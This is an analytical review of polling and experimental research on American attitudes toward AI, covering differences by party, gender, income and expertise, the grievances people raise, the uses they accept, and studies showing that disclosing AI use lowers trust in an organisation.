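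Party now predicts a person's overall view of AI about as well as age does. In the Ipsos poll, Democrats and Republicans differed by 16 points, while under-30s and people aged 40 and over differed by 12. But neither party's voters are pro-AI as a group. Republicans split almost evenly, with 51% calling AI good for society and 47% calling it bad, and most of them lean the same way as Democrats on jobs, data centres and regulation.

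### Gender, income, race and occupation

Pew's February survey gives the fullest breakdown by other traits. The attitude columns show what people expected of AI over the next 20 years.

| Group | Bad for society | Good for society | Bad for them | Good for them | Use chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 36% | 22% | 27% | 29% | 50% |
| Women | 43% | 11% | 33% | 17% | 47% |
| Lower income | 40% | 14% | 32% | 17% | 41% |
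| Middle income | 42% | 16% | 32% | 22% | 49% |
| Upper income | 33% | 23% | 24% | 34% | 66% |
| White | 43% | 15% | 33% | 21% | 46% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 18% | 26% | 23% | 49% |
| Black | 35% | 15% | 26% | 20% | 49% |
| Asian | 24% | 30% | 20% | 41% | 70% |

Women are more likely than men to view AI negatively, and the gap is wider for positive views, which fewer women hold. Women are also more likely to think that AI is advancing too quickly (68% against 58%). Unfamiliarity is a weak explanation, because men were 11 points more likely than women to use chatbots in 2024, but the difference was negligible by 2026. Fewer women use chatbots daily, however, and fewer say that chatbots make them more productive (25% against 35%). Women may have found AI less useful, or they may weigh its risks more heavily, but Pew's questions cannot distinguish between these explanations.

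Income divides Americans more on what AI will do for them than on what it will do for the country. In the upper income tier (above about $155,600 for a household of three), people who expect AI to be good for them outnumber those who expect harm by ten percentage points. In the lower tier (below about $51,900), those who expect harm lead by 15 points. Yet even the upper tier expects AI to do society more harm than good, by ten points.

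These are all raw gaps between groups that also differ in other ways. Women have lower incomes than men on average, for example, so part of the gender gap could be an income gap. Pew found that the difference between Asian adults and other Americans persisted after accounting for gender, age, income and education. The Asian sample covers only English speakers and has a margin of error of 5.6 points, but the gaps are much larger than that. Despite their greater optimism, Asian Americans reported more day-to-day worry about AI than white Americans, Rethink Priorities found in 2025, although they also viewed faster development more favourably.

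Pew's tables do not split opinion by education, but other results cast doubt on the idea that better-informed people are less hostile. Among adults who had heard a lot about AI, 39% expected it to harm society, compared with 41% of those who had heard a little. Rutgers University asked 5,154 adults, who were not randomly sampled, to mark 12 statements about AI as accurate or inaccurate. Daily users were much more likely than others to say that they understood how AI works, but they got 49% of the statements right, compared with an average of 48% for everyone. Greater knowledge therefore does not seem to explain why frequent users like AI better.

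Attitudes differ more by frequency of use than by any of these traits. In Gallup's Gen Z survey, 59% of people who never used AI said it made them angry, compared with 18% of daily users. This gap is also unadjusted for other differences between the groups, and some people may avoid AI because it makes them angry.

National polls are of little use for measuring the views of particular occupations, including the illustrators, writers and musicians whose work AI can imitate. A sample of 5,000 would include about 50 people from an occupation that employs 1% of adults. The margin of error for 50 people is about 14 percentage points even before weighting, so the poll could detect only very large differences. Measuring the views of one profession requires a survey of that profession, and academics have studied AI researchers more closely in this way than any other profession.

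### AI experts and the public

People who work on AI expect far more good from it than the public does. Pew asked about 1,000 AI experts and more than 5,000 American adults the same questions, and Pew researcher Eileen Yam discussed the results with 80,000 Hours.

| Expectation of AI | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| It will make people more productive | 74% | 17% |
| Positive impact on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
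| Positive impact on the economy | 69% | 21% |
| It will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| It will harm them personally | 15% | 43% |

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compared a larger survey, of 4,260 researchers in 92 countries who had written AI papers, with official surveys of the British public. The two groups disagreed much less about AI's harms than about its benefits. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public, and 9% of researchers and 28% of the public said that the risks outweighed the benefits. But both groups picked the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth most common choice was worse customer service, and the researchers' was less social contact.

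The researchers also named their biggest worry in their own words. About 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% jobs. Only 3% named threats to human existence, but the question asked for a single worry, so the other 97% did not necessarily dismiss such threats.

The gap on benefits has several possible causes. Experts know the technology better and may see uses for it that others miss. They also chose to work in the field, and Yam agreed with her interviewer that people who expected AI to do harm might not have gone into it, or might have left. Experts' pay and standing also depend on AI's success. Demographic differences contribute little. Men made up 81% of O'Donovan's sample, but if the American public had the same balance of men and women, the share expecting AI to be good for society in Pew's February survey would rise only from 16% to about 20%.

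The comparison is limited because only about 5% of the researchers invited to take O'Donovan's survey completed it, and those with strong views may have been the most likely to reply. The survey answers also date from the summer of 2024, and the British figures from 2023. AI systems have become far more capable since then, so researchers may now be more hopeful, more alarmed or both.

The gap matters for organisations because the people who decide to adopt AI are often more like the experts than the customers. A manager who mainly sees gains in productivity may not foresee that a customer could see no benefit. Agreement about harms is a more promising starting point, since a company's engineers and its critics may well share the same worries.

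### The United States and other countries

Americans are unusually negative about AI. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew has surveyed. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that, in a 2026 survey of 32 countries, Americans were the most likely to think AI would make their country's economy worse. Like Americans, people in Britain, Canada and Australia were more nervous and less excited about AI than the rest of the world, as they had been in 2025.

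One explanation is that AI has helped American workers less, or that they notice its benefits less. In the United States, 49% of workers told Ipsos that AI had saved them time at work, compared with an average of 62% across the 32 countries. Weak trust in regulators may add to the worry. In spring 2025, 44% of Americans said they trusted their government to regulate AI effectively, while 47% said they did not.

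Culture is another possible explanation. Yam noticed that many Americans mentioned *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, two films about murderous machines, when explaining in their own words why AI seemed risky. The films may have influenced people's first impressions of chatbots, but they are decades old, so they can't explain why American concern jumped after 2022. Audiences all over the world have also seen them, so they do little to explain why Americans worry more than others.

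The four English-speaking countries might have similar attitudes because they share news and social media. But they are also rich and have many office workers whose jobs involve writing and analysis, which could produce the same result without a common culture. The best test is a comparison with rich countries that speak other languages. If those countries were as nervous as Britain and Canada, wealth would be the more likely cause.

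Comparisons with poorer countries are less reliable because international polls often recruit people online. Online polls can reach nearly everyone in the United States, but in a country such as India, respondents are more likely than the general population to live in cities, hold degrees and earn a good income. These may be the people with the most to gain from AI.

Pew's American figures give an idea of how much this could matter. In February, the share of all adults who expected AI to have a negative effect on society was 24 points larger than the share who expected a positive one. A poll of only upper-income Americans would have put that gap at ten points, and would have found that people expected AI to be good for them personally when the country as a whole expected the opposite. An error of that size could explain a modest difference between a rich country and a poor one, but not a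 very large one. The problem matters much less when comparing the United States with Britain, Canada or Australia, where online samples come closer to covering everyone.

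## What people object to and what they accept

Someone who expects to lose their job to AI and someone who thinks chatbots make children lazy give pollsters the same negative answer, but they would object to different things a company might do. Predicting which organisations will suffer from hostility to AI therefore requires separating these complaints.

### Worries people agree with and worries they raise themselves

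Pollsters can give people a list of harms to rate or ask them for their own reasons. Ipsos used a list in October 2026, and ABC News reported how many Americans saw a "high risk" of each harm. In a Pew survey, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) found that 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high, and asked those people to give their own main reason. The table matches the two sets of answers as closely as their categories allow.

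| Worry | Ipsos: adults who see a "high risk" | Pew: worried adults who gave this reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking (Ipsos); crime and other malicious use (Pew) | 73% | 11% |
| Job losses | 65% | 9% |
| Losing the ability to decide without AI (Ipsos); weaker human abilities and connections (Pew) | 62% | 27% |
| Economic inequality | 54% | Not among the five main reasons |
| Human extinction (Ipsos); loss of control over AI (Pew) | 33% | 17% |
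| False or unreliable information | No figure | 18% |

Job losses come second on Ipsos's list, at 65%, but only 9% of Pew's worried group brought them up, according to figures that 80,000 Hours discussed with Eileen Yam. Pew's survey is 16 months older, which explains part of the gap. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of respondents who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, but a 14-point rise is too small to explain the whole gap.

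Most of the gap between the Ipsos and Pew figures must come from the method, as it did with the questions about voters' priorities. Ipsos's five percentages add up to 287, so the average American rated almost three of the five risks as high. Pew had people answer in their own words, and people who do that usually mention only one or two things. Ipsos's figures are therefore a better guide to how many people would find an accusation against a company believable. Pew's are a better guide to how many might make the accusation without first hearing it from a journalist or campaigner.

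### Jobs

Pollsters get similar answers about jobs however they word the question. The share of Americans who expected fewer jobs was 71% in Pew's June survey, 70% in Quinnipiac's March poll and 65% in a May poll by CBS News (2026). These answers are forecasts, though, and someone can expect fewer jobs without blaming the companies that adopt AI.

Fewer people worry about losing their own job to AI than about anyone in their household losing one. About half of Americans fear that AI could put someone in their household out of work (Lange and Rozen, 2026). Among employed people, 41% told the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) that they worried about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 30% of workers were concerned that AI could make their own job obsolete, according to eWeek's *Most Americans Now Say AI Will Do More Harm Than Good*. "Obsolete"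 is a stronger word than "hours cut", which may explain the gap between the last two results.

When an employer brings in AI, a large minority of its staff may fear for their own jobs. Most of its customers already believe that AI destroys jobs, and they may take any redundancies as confirmation.

### Human abilities and relationships

The most common reason people gave Pew for concern about AI was that it weakens human skills and connections, for example by making people lazy or less able to think critically. In the same survey, Pew also asked how AI would affect four human abilities.

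| Ability | AI will make it worse | AI will make it better |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking creatively | 53% | 16% |
| Forming meaningful relationships | 50% | 5% |
| Making difficult decisions | 40% | 19% |
| Solving problems | 38% | 29% |

Opinion is closest to even on AI's effect on problem-solving, where a chatbot's help is easiest to see, and almost no one is optimistic about its effect on relationships. Kennedy and colleagues also found that 51% of Americans were extremely or very concerned that people would get worse at doing things on their own, compared with 21% who were as concerned about people missing opportunities by being too reluctant to use AI. Advertisements that warn customers not to be left behind therefore appeal to the less common fear.

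People also worry about AI's effect on children. One teacher told Pew that children need to struggle with difficult work to develop curiosity and problem-solving skills, and that AI lets them avoid it. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 79% of Americans are concerned about children's development, but the question covered technology as a whole, including phones and social media, which worried parents long before chatbots existed.

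### Privacy, false information, energy and art

Privacy produces some of the most lopsided results in any poll on AI, though the Ipsos list covers it only where it overlaps with hacking. Gottfried and colleagues found that 71% of Americans expected AI to make their personal information less secure, while 3% expected it to become more secure. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that 63% of voters thought AI hurt privacy and 13% thought it helped. That margin of 50 points compares with 35 for job creation and only five for people's daily lives. Among adults who don't use chatbots, 54% told Pew Research Center that concern about how their personal information would be used was a major reason for not using them, second to a lack of interest (60%).

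False information worries people partly because they doubt they can spot it. Kennedy and colleagues found that 76% of respondents thought it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or a person had made a picture, video or text, while 53% had little or no confidence that they could.

Complaints about energy and water mostly concern data centres. Among people who opposed one in their own community, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% water use, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* (2026). RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports another poll, in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses. This conflicts with Pew's open answers, in which energy was not among the five main reasons. Offering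 two energy problems as answers will lead more people to name energy, so the poll is weak evidence that electricity bills matter more to people than jobs.

Concern for artists' rights is the objection with the least polling evidence. It appears neither in the Ipsos list nor among Pew's five main reasons. The evidence for it comes from organised conflict, such as copyright lawsuits and union demands for limits on the use of workers' voices and faces. Even if few people share this objection, it could seriously damage a publisher, which depends on authors and illustrators for its books.

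### How many Americans fear extinction

Polls give consistent results on jobs but not on whether AI could wipe out humanity. In September, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Jain's earlier *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported that far fewer called extinction likely in a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine *The Argument*.

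| Source | Date in 2026 | What people agreed to | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September | They are at least somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% |
| The Express Tribune | September | There is a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | About two-thirds |
| Ipsos | October | There is a high risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% |
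| Jain | May–June | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |

Much of the problem is the word "concerned". A comment under *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a post on the effective altruism movement's discussion forum, points out that a similar YouGov question can be read in two ways. Respondents may report how worried they are given how likely they think extinction is, or how bad they think extinction would be. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably answer "not so concerned" on the first reading and "very concerned" on the second. Quinnipiac's wording makes it even easier to express concern, since AI "could potentially threaten" humanity without ever harming it.

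The 73% shows that most Americans don't dismiss the idea, but not that three-quarters of them expect AI to kill everyone. Ipsos's 33% doesn't measure how many think extinction probable either, because people may call a one-in-twenty chance of something terrible a high risk. Jain's 27% comes closest to measuring that belief, but the belief seems to have little effect on people's politics. Only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who called extinction likely, or 25% of all voters, left it out. They may think extinction is far off or that politicians can't prevent it, or they may have agreed to a statement they had hardly considered.

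Many people also say they are concerned about other dangers when surveys ask. In 2023, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race, but at least four other possible causes of human extinction worried more people. When YouGov later asked about "a technology" without naming one, 41% were concerned. AI is a technology, so consistent respondents should have been at least as concerned about the broader category, unless concern had fallen between the two surveys.

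The question about AI can still show a trend despite its wording. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The rise among liberals is too large to be explained by the question's wording, whatever they take "concerned" to mean.

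Losing control of AI can also take forms other than extinction. The 17% in Pew's survey who mentioned control are about 10% of all adults (17% of 57%), and some of them meant that governments would regulate too slowly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. But when the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

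### Which uses people accept

Americans who dislike AI overall still approve of many uses of it. Kennedy and colleagues asked what role AI should play in ten areas of life.

| Area | AI should play at least a small role |
|---|---|
| Forecasting the weather | 74% |
| Searching for financial crimes | 70% |
| Searching for fraud in benefit claims | 70% |
| Developing new medicines | 66% |
| Identifying suspects in a crime | 61% |
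| Providing mental health support | 46% |
| Selecting jurors | 33% |
| Deciding how to govern the country | 27% |

Respondents objected most to AI in religion and matchmaking. Some 73% wanted it to have no role in advising people about their faith in God, and 66% wanted it to have none in judging whether two people could fall in love. Sixty per cent said the same of governing the country.

The popular uses of AI involve searching large amounts of data for something that people can check afterwards, such as whether it rained or whether a drug works. In the unpopular ones, people seem to value having a person make the judgement, however well a machine might do it. The danger of a mistake doesn't explain the difference. Far more people accept AI in police work than in dating, even though naming the wrong suspect can ruin someone's life and a bad match usually does little harm.

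In March 2026, Quinnipiac University pollsters asked who should read medical scans if AI proved more accurate than a human. Eighty-one per cent of respondents still wanted AI and a human together, and 3% wanted AI alone, eWeek reports. Most respondents might accept AI in this role if a doctor stayed involved, but greater accuracy alone would not satisfy them.

Acceptance of AI's analytical uses varies with education. Among people with postgraduate degrees, 85% say AI should have a role in developing medicines, compared with 52% of those with no more than a high school diploma. Majorities at every level of education reject AI in matchmaking. A drug company might therefore win people over by explaining what its AI does, but a dating service probably could not.

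People also care about having a choice. In the same survey, 73% were willing to let AI help them at least a little with daily tasks, but 57% felt they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives. The share who wanted more control rose from 55% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. A bank that adds a chatbot can give customers that control by keeping its telephone line open.

### Which organisations each grievance exposes

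The pairings below are inferences from the complaints themselves. General polls about AI do not test how people would react to a particular organisation.

| Grievance | Organisations most exposed | Conduct likely to provoke it |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses | Employers with many office or call-centre staff | Announcing AI and redundancies together |
| Weaker abilities and relationships | Schools, churches, dating services, counsellors | Using AI where people expect a person |
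| Harm to children | Schools, toy makers, social media companies | Giving children a chatbot |
| Hacking and loss of privacy | Banks, hospitals, insurers | Putting customers' records into an AI system |
| False information | Newspapers, political campaigns | Publishing realistic AI images or unchecked AI text |
| Artists' rights | Publishers, film studios, advertisers | Replacing commissioned work with AI output |
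| Energy and water | Data-centre owners, power companies | Building where bills are rising or water is short |
| Concentrated wealth | AI companies and their investors | Promising huge profits while predicting mass unemployment |
| Loss of control | AI developers | Releasing systems that act without supervision |

What an organisation uses AI for matters as much as what kind of organisation it is. Most Americans (70%) accept a bank using AI to search for fraud, and the bank mainly risks objections about privacy. If the same bank replaces its branch staff with a chatbot, it also faces complaints about the loss of jobs and human contact. A newspaper that publishes AI-written articles with AI illustrations faces objections about jobs, false information, artists' rights and human judgement all at once, while a weather service that uses AI faces hardly any of these.

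### Whether the real target is the elite

Some writers think opposition to AI is mainly opposition to the elites behind it, which a list of separate grievances does not capture. The journalist Jasmine Sun describes "AI populism" as a worldview in which people resist AI as a project that billionaires are forcing on the public, and care little whether ChatGPT is useful (Sun (2026), in *AI populism's warning shots*). Precariat Musings' *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash* (2026) extends the argument to most hostility to AI in English-speaking countries. It argues that elites have kept most of the gains from economic change since about 1980, so workers do not believe elites' promises to share the gains from AI. People in China are more positive about AI, according to the essay, because their living standards have risen fast and they trust their leaders to keep their promises.

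Several results fit this view. In September, 45% of Americans told Quinnipiac they had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, and another 29% said "not so much". Most Americans also doubt that companies will use AI responsibly or that the government can regulate it. Young adults, whose opinion of AI has worsened most, are discontented more generally. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) found that 68% of Americans under 35 viewed socialism positively or neutrally, compared with 47% for capitalism. Wealthier people also like AI more. Fox News (2026) reports that 54% of voters in households earning $100,000 or more view it favourably.

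None of these results shows that distrust of elites causes dislike of AI. People who dislike AI for other reasons will naturally think badly of those who sell it, and richer people may simply gain more from using it. Sun also quotes the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey, who argues that people resist technologies that replace them at work and welcome those that let them do new things. His theory would explain why workers are hostile to AI even if they don't generally resent the rich. It fits retired people less well, since Americans aged 65 and over are as concerned about AI as anyone, though they may fear for their children's jobs.

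The anti-elite explanation accounts less well for the uses people accept. Large companies and governments would run most systems for finding fraud or developing medicines, yet most Americans want AI to have a role in both. Support was also the same, at 70%, for using AI to find financial crimes and for using it to check benefit claims. Resentment of elites should make the first use more popular, because people associate financial crimes with the rich, while most benefit claims come from people with little money.

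Inequality came fourth of five on the Ipsos list, so it is not the leading complaint either. Among Republicans, 47% called AI bad for society and 36% saw a high risk that it would increase inequality, so at least 11% think AI is bad for society without seeing that high risk. Hostility to elites also doesn't fit the timing well, because elites had been unpopular for years before concern about AI jumped between 2022 and 2023.

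An experiment could test whether people mainly object to elites. Researchers could describe the same AI tool to everyone, but tell a random third that it belonged to a large technology company, a third that it belonged to a public hospital and a third that it belonged to a local charity. If people do mainly object to elites, the hospital and the charity should face much less hostility than the company.

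Until someone runs such a test, the best reading is that distrust of powerful people worsens some grievances, especially those about jobs, privacy and wealth, but does not produce them all. The most common objection people give in their own words, that AI weakens human abilities and relationships, would apply whoever owned the technology. If a parish church with no ties to billionaires set up a chatbot to answer questions about God, it would still be using AI in the area where the largest share of Americans want it to have no role.

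## Why people trust an organisation less when they learn it used AI

People can dislike AI and still think well of a bank that uses it. Their dislike harms the bank's reputation only if they notice or suspect the AI, infer something from it about the bank's effort, honesty or quality, and then think less of the bank as a whole. Customers may not notice the AI, or may notice it and infer nothing. They may also decide that one advertisement was lazy without thinking any less of the bank.

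### Trust falls after a disclosure

Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, report 13 experiments on how disclosing AI use affects trust. More than 5,000 participants, including students, hiring managers, legal analysts and investors, rated their trust in a person or organisation that either disclosed using AI for a task or made no such disclosure. Trust was lower after a disclosure in all 13 experiments.

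Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, even though an advertisement is weak evidence of how well a firm is run. These figures are falls in the level of trust, so 18% is not the share of investors who would take their money elsewhere.

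Trust still fell when the disclosure was softened to say that AI had only proofread the work, or that a human had reviewed what the AI produced. Calling AI "just a tool" did not help either, according to *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*, an article by the two researchers for EGADE, a Mexican business school.

The penalty was smaller but still present among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate. Familiarity with AI and frequent use of it made no difference, which is surprising because frequent users have a much better opinion of AI in national polls.

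### What people infer from it

Schilke and Reimann think AI use reduces trust because it seems illegitimate, meaning improper for the setting. People expect human effort in work such as writing and judging, and disclosing AI use draws attention to the lack of it. Their paper *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026) divides this reaction into judgements about whether the way of working seems normal (typicality) and whether the person seems dedicated to the job (commitment) and genuine (authenticity).

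The researchers began by asking 130 Americans to imagine that an acquaintance, a human resources manager, had started using ChatGPT to screen job applicants. Seventy-six had concerns about whether this was appropriate, and the other 54, about four in ten, had none. Asked to explain their concerns, one person complained that the manager was "outsourcing her job to an unreliable piece of technology", and others mentioned laziness or insincerity. The questions steered these answers, because they covered common practice, doing the job properly and sincerity in turn. The replies therefore illustrate the complaints well but can't show how often people would raise each one unprompted.

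In the experiment that followed, 94 people imagined working at a warehouse whose managing director had sent a colleague a notice of dismissal. A randomly chosen group learned that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the rest saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it. The difference is a Cohen's d of 0.46, more than twice the size conventionally called small, but with so few participants the true value could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.87. People also particularly expect a personal letter when someone is dismissed, so the loss of trust may be smaller for a routine task. Pooled results from many studies are better evidence of the usual size.

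The disclosure also lowered ratings of the director's typicality, commitment and authenticity. The results are consistent with a sequence in which people first find his conduct unusual, then question whether he cares about his job and means what he writes, and therefore trust him less. But the researchers randomised only the disclosure, so participants may instead have lost trust in the director for some other reason and then rated his commitment lower as a result. Schilke and Reimann accept that their design cannot establish the order. The order matters because a reaction that starts with surprise should weaken as AI becomes routine, while an objection to laziness could last much longer.

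People can think less of someone for using AI even when it doesn't change their trust in the work. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a study by Rae in which labelling a text as AI-assisted did not change how much readers trusted its quality, but they thought its creator was less qualified and had put in less effort.

In advertising, people may also suspect that someone is manipulating them. Wortel and colleagues (2025), in *Disclaimer! This content is AI-generated*, ran an experiment in which 304 people saw an AI-made advertisement with or without a disclosure. The disclosure made people more aware of AI's role and more critical of the advertisement as an attempt to persuade them, and these changes were associated with lower trust in both the advertisement and the organisation. They also found a path by which the disclosure increased trust, perhaps because some people took it as a sign of honesty.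 Again, only the disclosure was randomly assigned, so the evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence that disclosure matters.

### When people cannot tell

Most of these experiments told participants that AI was involved, but in ordinary life people often have to guess, and they guess badly. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,870 British adults online and had them all read the same article about protests in California from The Conversation, a news site written by academics. A random quarter saw the original news agency photograph without a credit, and another quarter saw it with one. The rest saw a closely matched image made by OpenAI's image generator DALL·E, with or without a label identifying it as AI.

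Participants then chose whether to receive the site's free weekly newsletter. Afterwards they answered a yes-or-no question about whether the image was AI-generated. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the study's regression results.

| Image | Thought it was AI | Signed up, everyone | Signed up, thought it was real | Signed up, thought it was AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47% | 36.5% | 41% | 31% |
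| Real photograph, credited | 43% | 39.3% | 42% | 36% |
| AI image, no label | 46% | 37.0% | 42% | 31% |
| AI image, labelled | 52% | 37.2% | 41% | 33% |

Nearly half of those who saw the real photograph without a credit thought it was AI-generated, about the same share as for the unlabelled AI image. Even when the AI image was labelled as made by DALL·E, only 52% said it was AI-generated. Using an AI image had no measurable effect on average demand for the newsletter. Overall sign-up rates were within three points of each other, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

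Sign-ups differed much more by what people believed about the image. In the two versions without a credit or label, people who thought the image was AI-generated were about ten points less likely to sign up, whether or not they were right. The experiment cannot establish that suspicion of AI causes a news outlet to lose a quarter of its new subscribers.

Adena and colleagues could randomise the image and the label, but not whether participants believed the image was AI-generated. Someone who distrusts the media may be quick to suspect that a photograph is fake and may also refuse newsletters. Participants also decided about the newsletter before saying whether they thought the image was AI-generated, so some who declined it may have then viewed the article more critically. Others were probably guessing about the image, since the question had no "not sure" option.

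The researchers tried to solve this with a method called instrumental variables. Randomly chosen participants saw a label on the AI image, which made them more likely to think it was AI. The method uses only the differences in belief that the label caused. For sign-ups, it gave an estimated fall of 27 points with a standard error of 37, which is compatible with a very large loss, no loss or a gain. The estimated fall in people's ratings of the outlet's quality was significant. However, the method assumes that the label affects opinion only through what people believe about the image, and at least one participant took it to mean that AI had written the whole article.

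A simpler comparison gives cleaner evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned people to see either the labelled AI image or the credited photograph. Those who saw the AI image rated the outlet about 0.15 standard deviations lower. The labelled AI image therefore reduced trust slightly, though the effect appeared in ratings but not in sign-ups.

The lack of an average effect on sign-ups doesn't prove that suspicion is harmless, either. Adding the label to the AI image raised the share of people who thought it was AI-generated by about six percentage points. If that belief reduced sign-ups by ten points, the average would fall by only about 0.6 points (6% of 10), far too little for this experiment to detect.

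### Why experiments on news disagree

Studies of news outlets have produced more mixed results than the 13 disclosure experiments. Licenji and Hoxha (2026), in *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”*, reviewed 47 studies of how audiences react to AI in journalism. Most of the comparisons found no difference in credibility or trust between news attributed to AI and news attributed to journalists. Only ten studies examined disclosures specifically, and most of those found either no effect or one that depended on the circumstances.

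UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes two other experiments, conducted in 2022 with more than 4,000 participants, in which labelling a story as AI-generated reduced people's trust in it by 7 to 14 percentage points. Trust fell whether the story was true or false, so the label did not help readers tell true stories from false ones.

Much of the disagreement may come from what readers think a label means. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested the label on headlines written by AI and by people. Readers were sceptical of labelled headlines even when the headlines were true or written by people, because they assumed that AI had done all the work. Licenji and Hoxha also found scepticism more likely when a disclosure implied full automation and gave no sign of human oversight. Readers who react this way object to the lack of an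 editor as much as to the use of AI.

The studies also measure different things. Many measure whether readers find an article credible, while Schilke and Reimann measured whether people would trust whoever used the AI. Readers can accept a text and still think less of its source. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which labelling messages about public policy as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, even though most participants believed the label.

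The most direct evidence about outlets comes from Trusting News, a non-profit that advises newsrooms. Its *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* describes work with ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland, which added disclosures to real stories and invited readers to respond. Of those who responded, 42% said the disclosure made them less likely to trust the story and 30% said it made them more likely to. These figures are a poor measure of the average effect because the readers chose to respond and were judging their own reactions.

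Trusting News and the journalism researcher Benjamin Toff also ran two randomised experiments with a broader sample of Americans. Disclosing that AI had transcribed interviews or analysed documents caused a small but statistically significant fall in trust in the outlet. The falls for drafting or summarising stories could have been due to chance, and trust barely fell for translation. This order is odd if people object to AI doing the journalist's work, since transcribing an interview takes much less judgement than writing a story.

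Readers' familiarity with the outlet may be part of the explanation. The experiment on transcription, document analysis and drafting used an invented news organisation, while the one on summaries and translation used USA Today and Swiss Info. Readers who already know an outlet have other evidence of its standards, so they may give a disclosure less weight. Schilke and Reimann likewise caution that their 2026 study concerns first encounters with strangers. If familiarity protects an organisation, studies of unfamiliar outlets or strangers overstate the risk to a trusted newspaper and are a better guide to the risk for a new one.

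Researchers also disagree about how much a disclosure should explain. In the Trusting News experiment, people had more confidence in the outlet when the label also explained how and why the outlet used AI and said that a human had checked the work, though confidence was highest with no label or a label saying that no AI was used. By contrast, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in the laboratory study *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, found that participants chose to subscribe to an invented outlet in 44% of sessions with one-line disclosures and 28% of sessions with detailed ones, although about two-thirds of participants preferred the detailed version.

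That study analysed only 34 people, and the gap between 14 of 32 decisions and 10 of 36 could easily be chance. The Trusting News result is probably the better guide because its sample was closer to the general public. Neither study found a label wording that left an outlet clearly better off than having no label.

### When AI use is a sign of carelessness

A reader who trusts an outlet less for using AI may be reasoning sensibly. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 30% of news outlets are careless, and that 80% of careless outlets use AI compared with 30% of careful ones. Out of 1,000 outlets, 300 are careless and 240 of those use AI. Of the 700 careful outlets, 210 use it. A reader who learns that an outlet uses AI knows that it is one of these 450, of which 240 are careless:

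P(careless, given AI use) = 240 / (240 + 210) ≈ 53%

Learning that the outlet uses AI raises the reader's suspicion that it is careless from 30% to 53%, even though the reader hasn't seen a single mistake. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence. If 70% of careful outlets, or 490 of them, used AI, the same discovery would raise the suspicion only to 240 / 730, or 33%. The table adds two more invented cases.

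| Careless outlets that use AI | Careful outlets that use AI | All outlets that use AI | Chance that an AI user is careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 45% | 53% |
| 80% | 70% | 73% | 33% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| 100% | 40% | 58% | 52% |

The penalty disappears when careful and careless outlets are equally likely to use AI, because readers then learn nothing about an outlet's standards from its AI use. Wider use of AI is not enough to remove the penalty. More outlets use AI in the last row than in the first, but the penalty is almost the same because careless outlets are still two and a half times as likely as careful ones to use it.

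Adena and colleagues explain their results with a similar model, in which the reader never learns for certain whether the outlet used AI and can only judge whether an image looks AI-made. If readers think careless outlets are more likely to publish such images, they will think less of a careful outlet when its real photograph looks AI-made.

The loss of trust depends on how many outlets readers believe use AI, rather than how many actually do. If careful outlets use AI without saying so, readers will hear about it mainly when something goes wrong, and they will keep associating it with carelessness even after that is no longer accurate. Each outlet may gain by keeping quiet, but the loss of trust then lasts longer for all of them.

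The example leaves out objections to the use of AI itself, so some of the penalty could remain even if everyone knew that good outlets used it. Someone who objects to a publisher replacing its illustrators may not be judging the quality of its books at all. The same is true of someone who wants a person to write a letter of dismissal.

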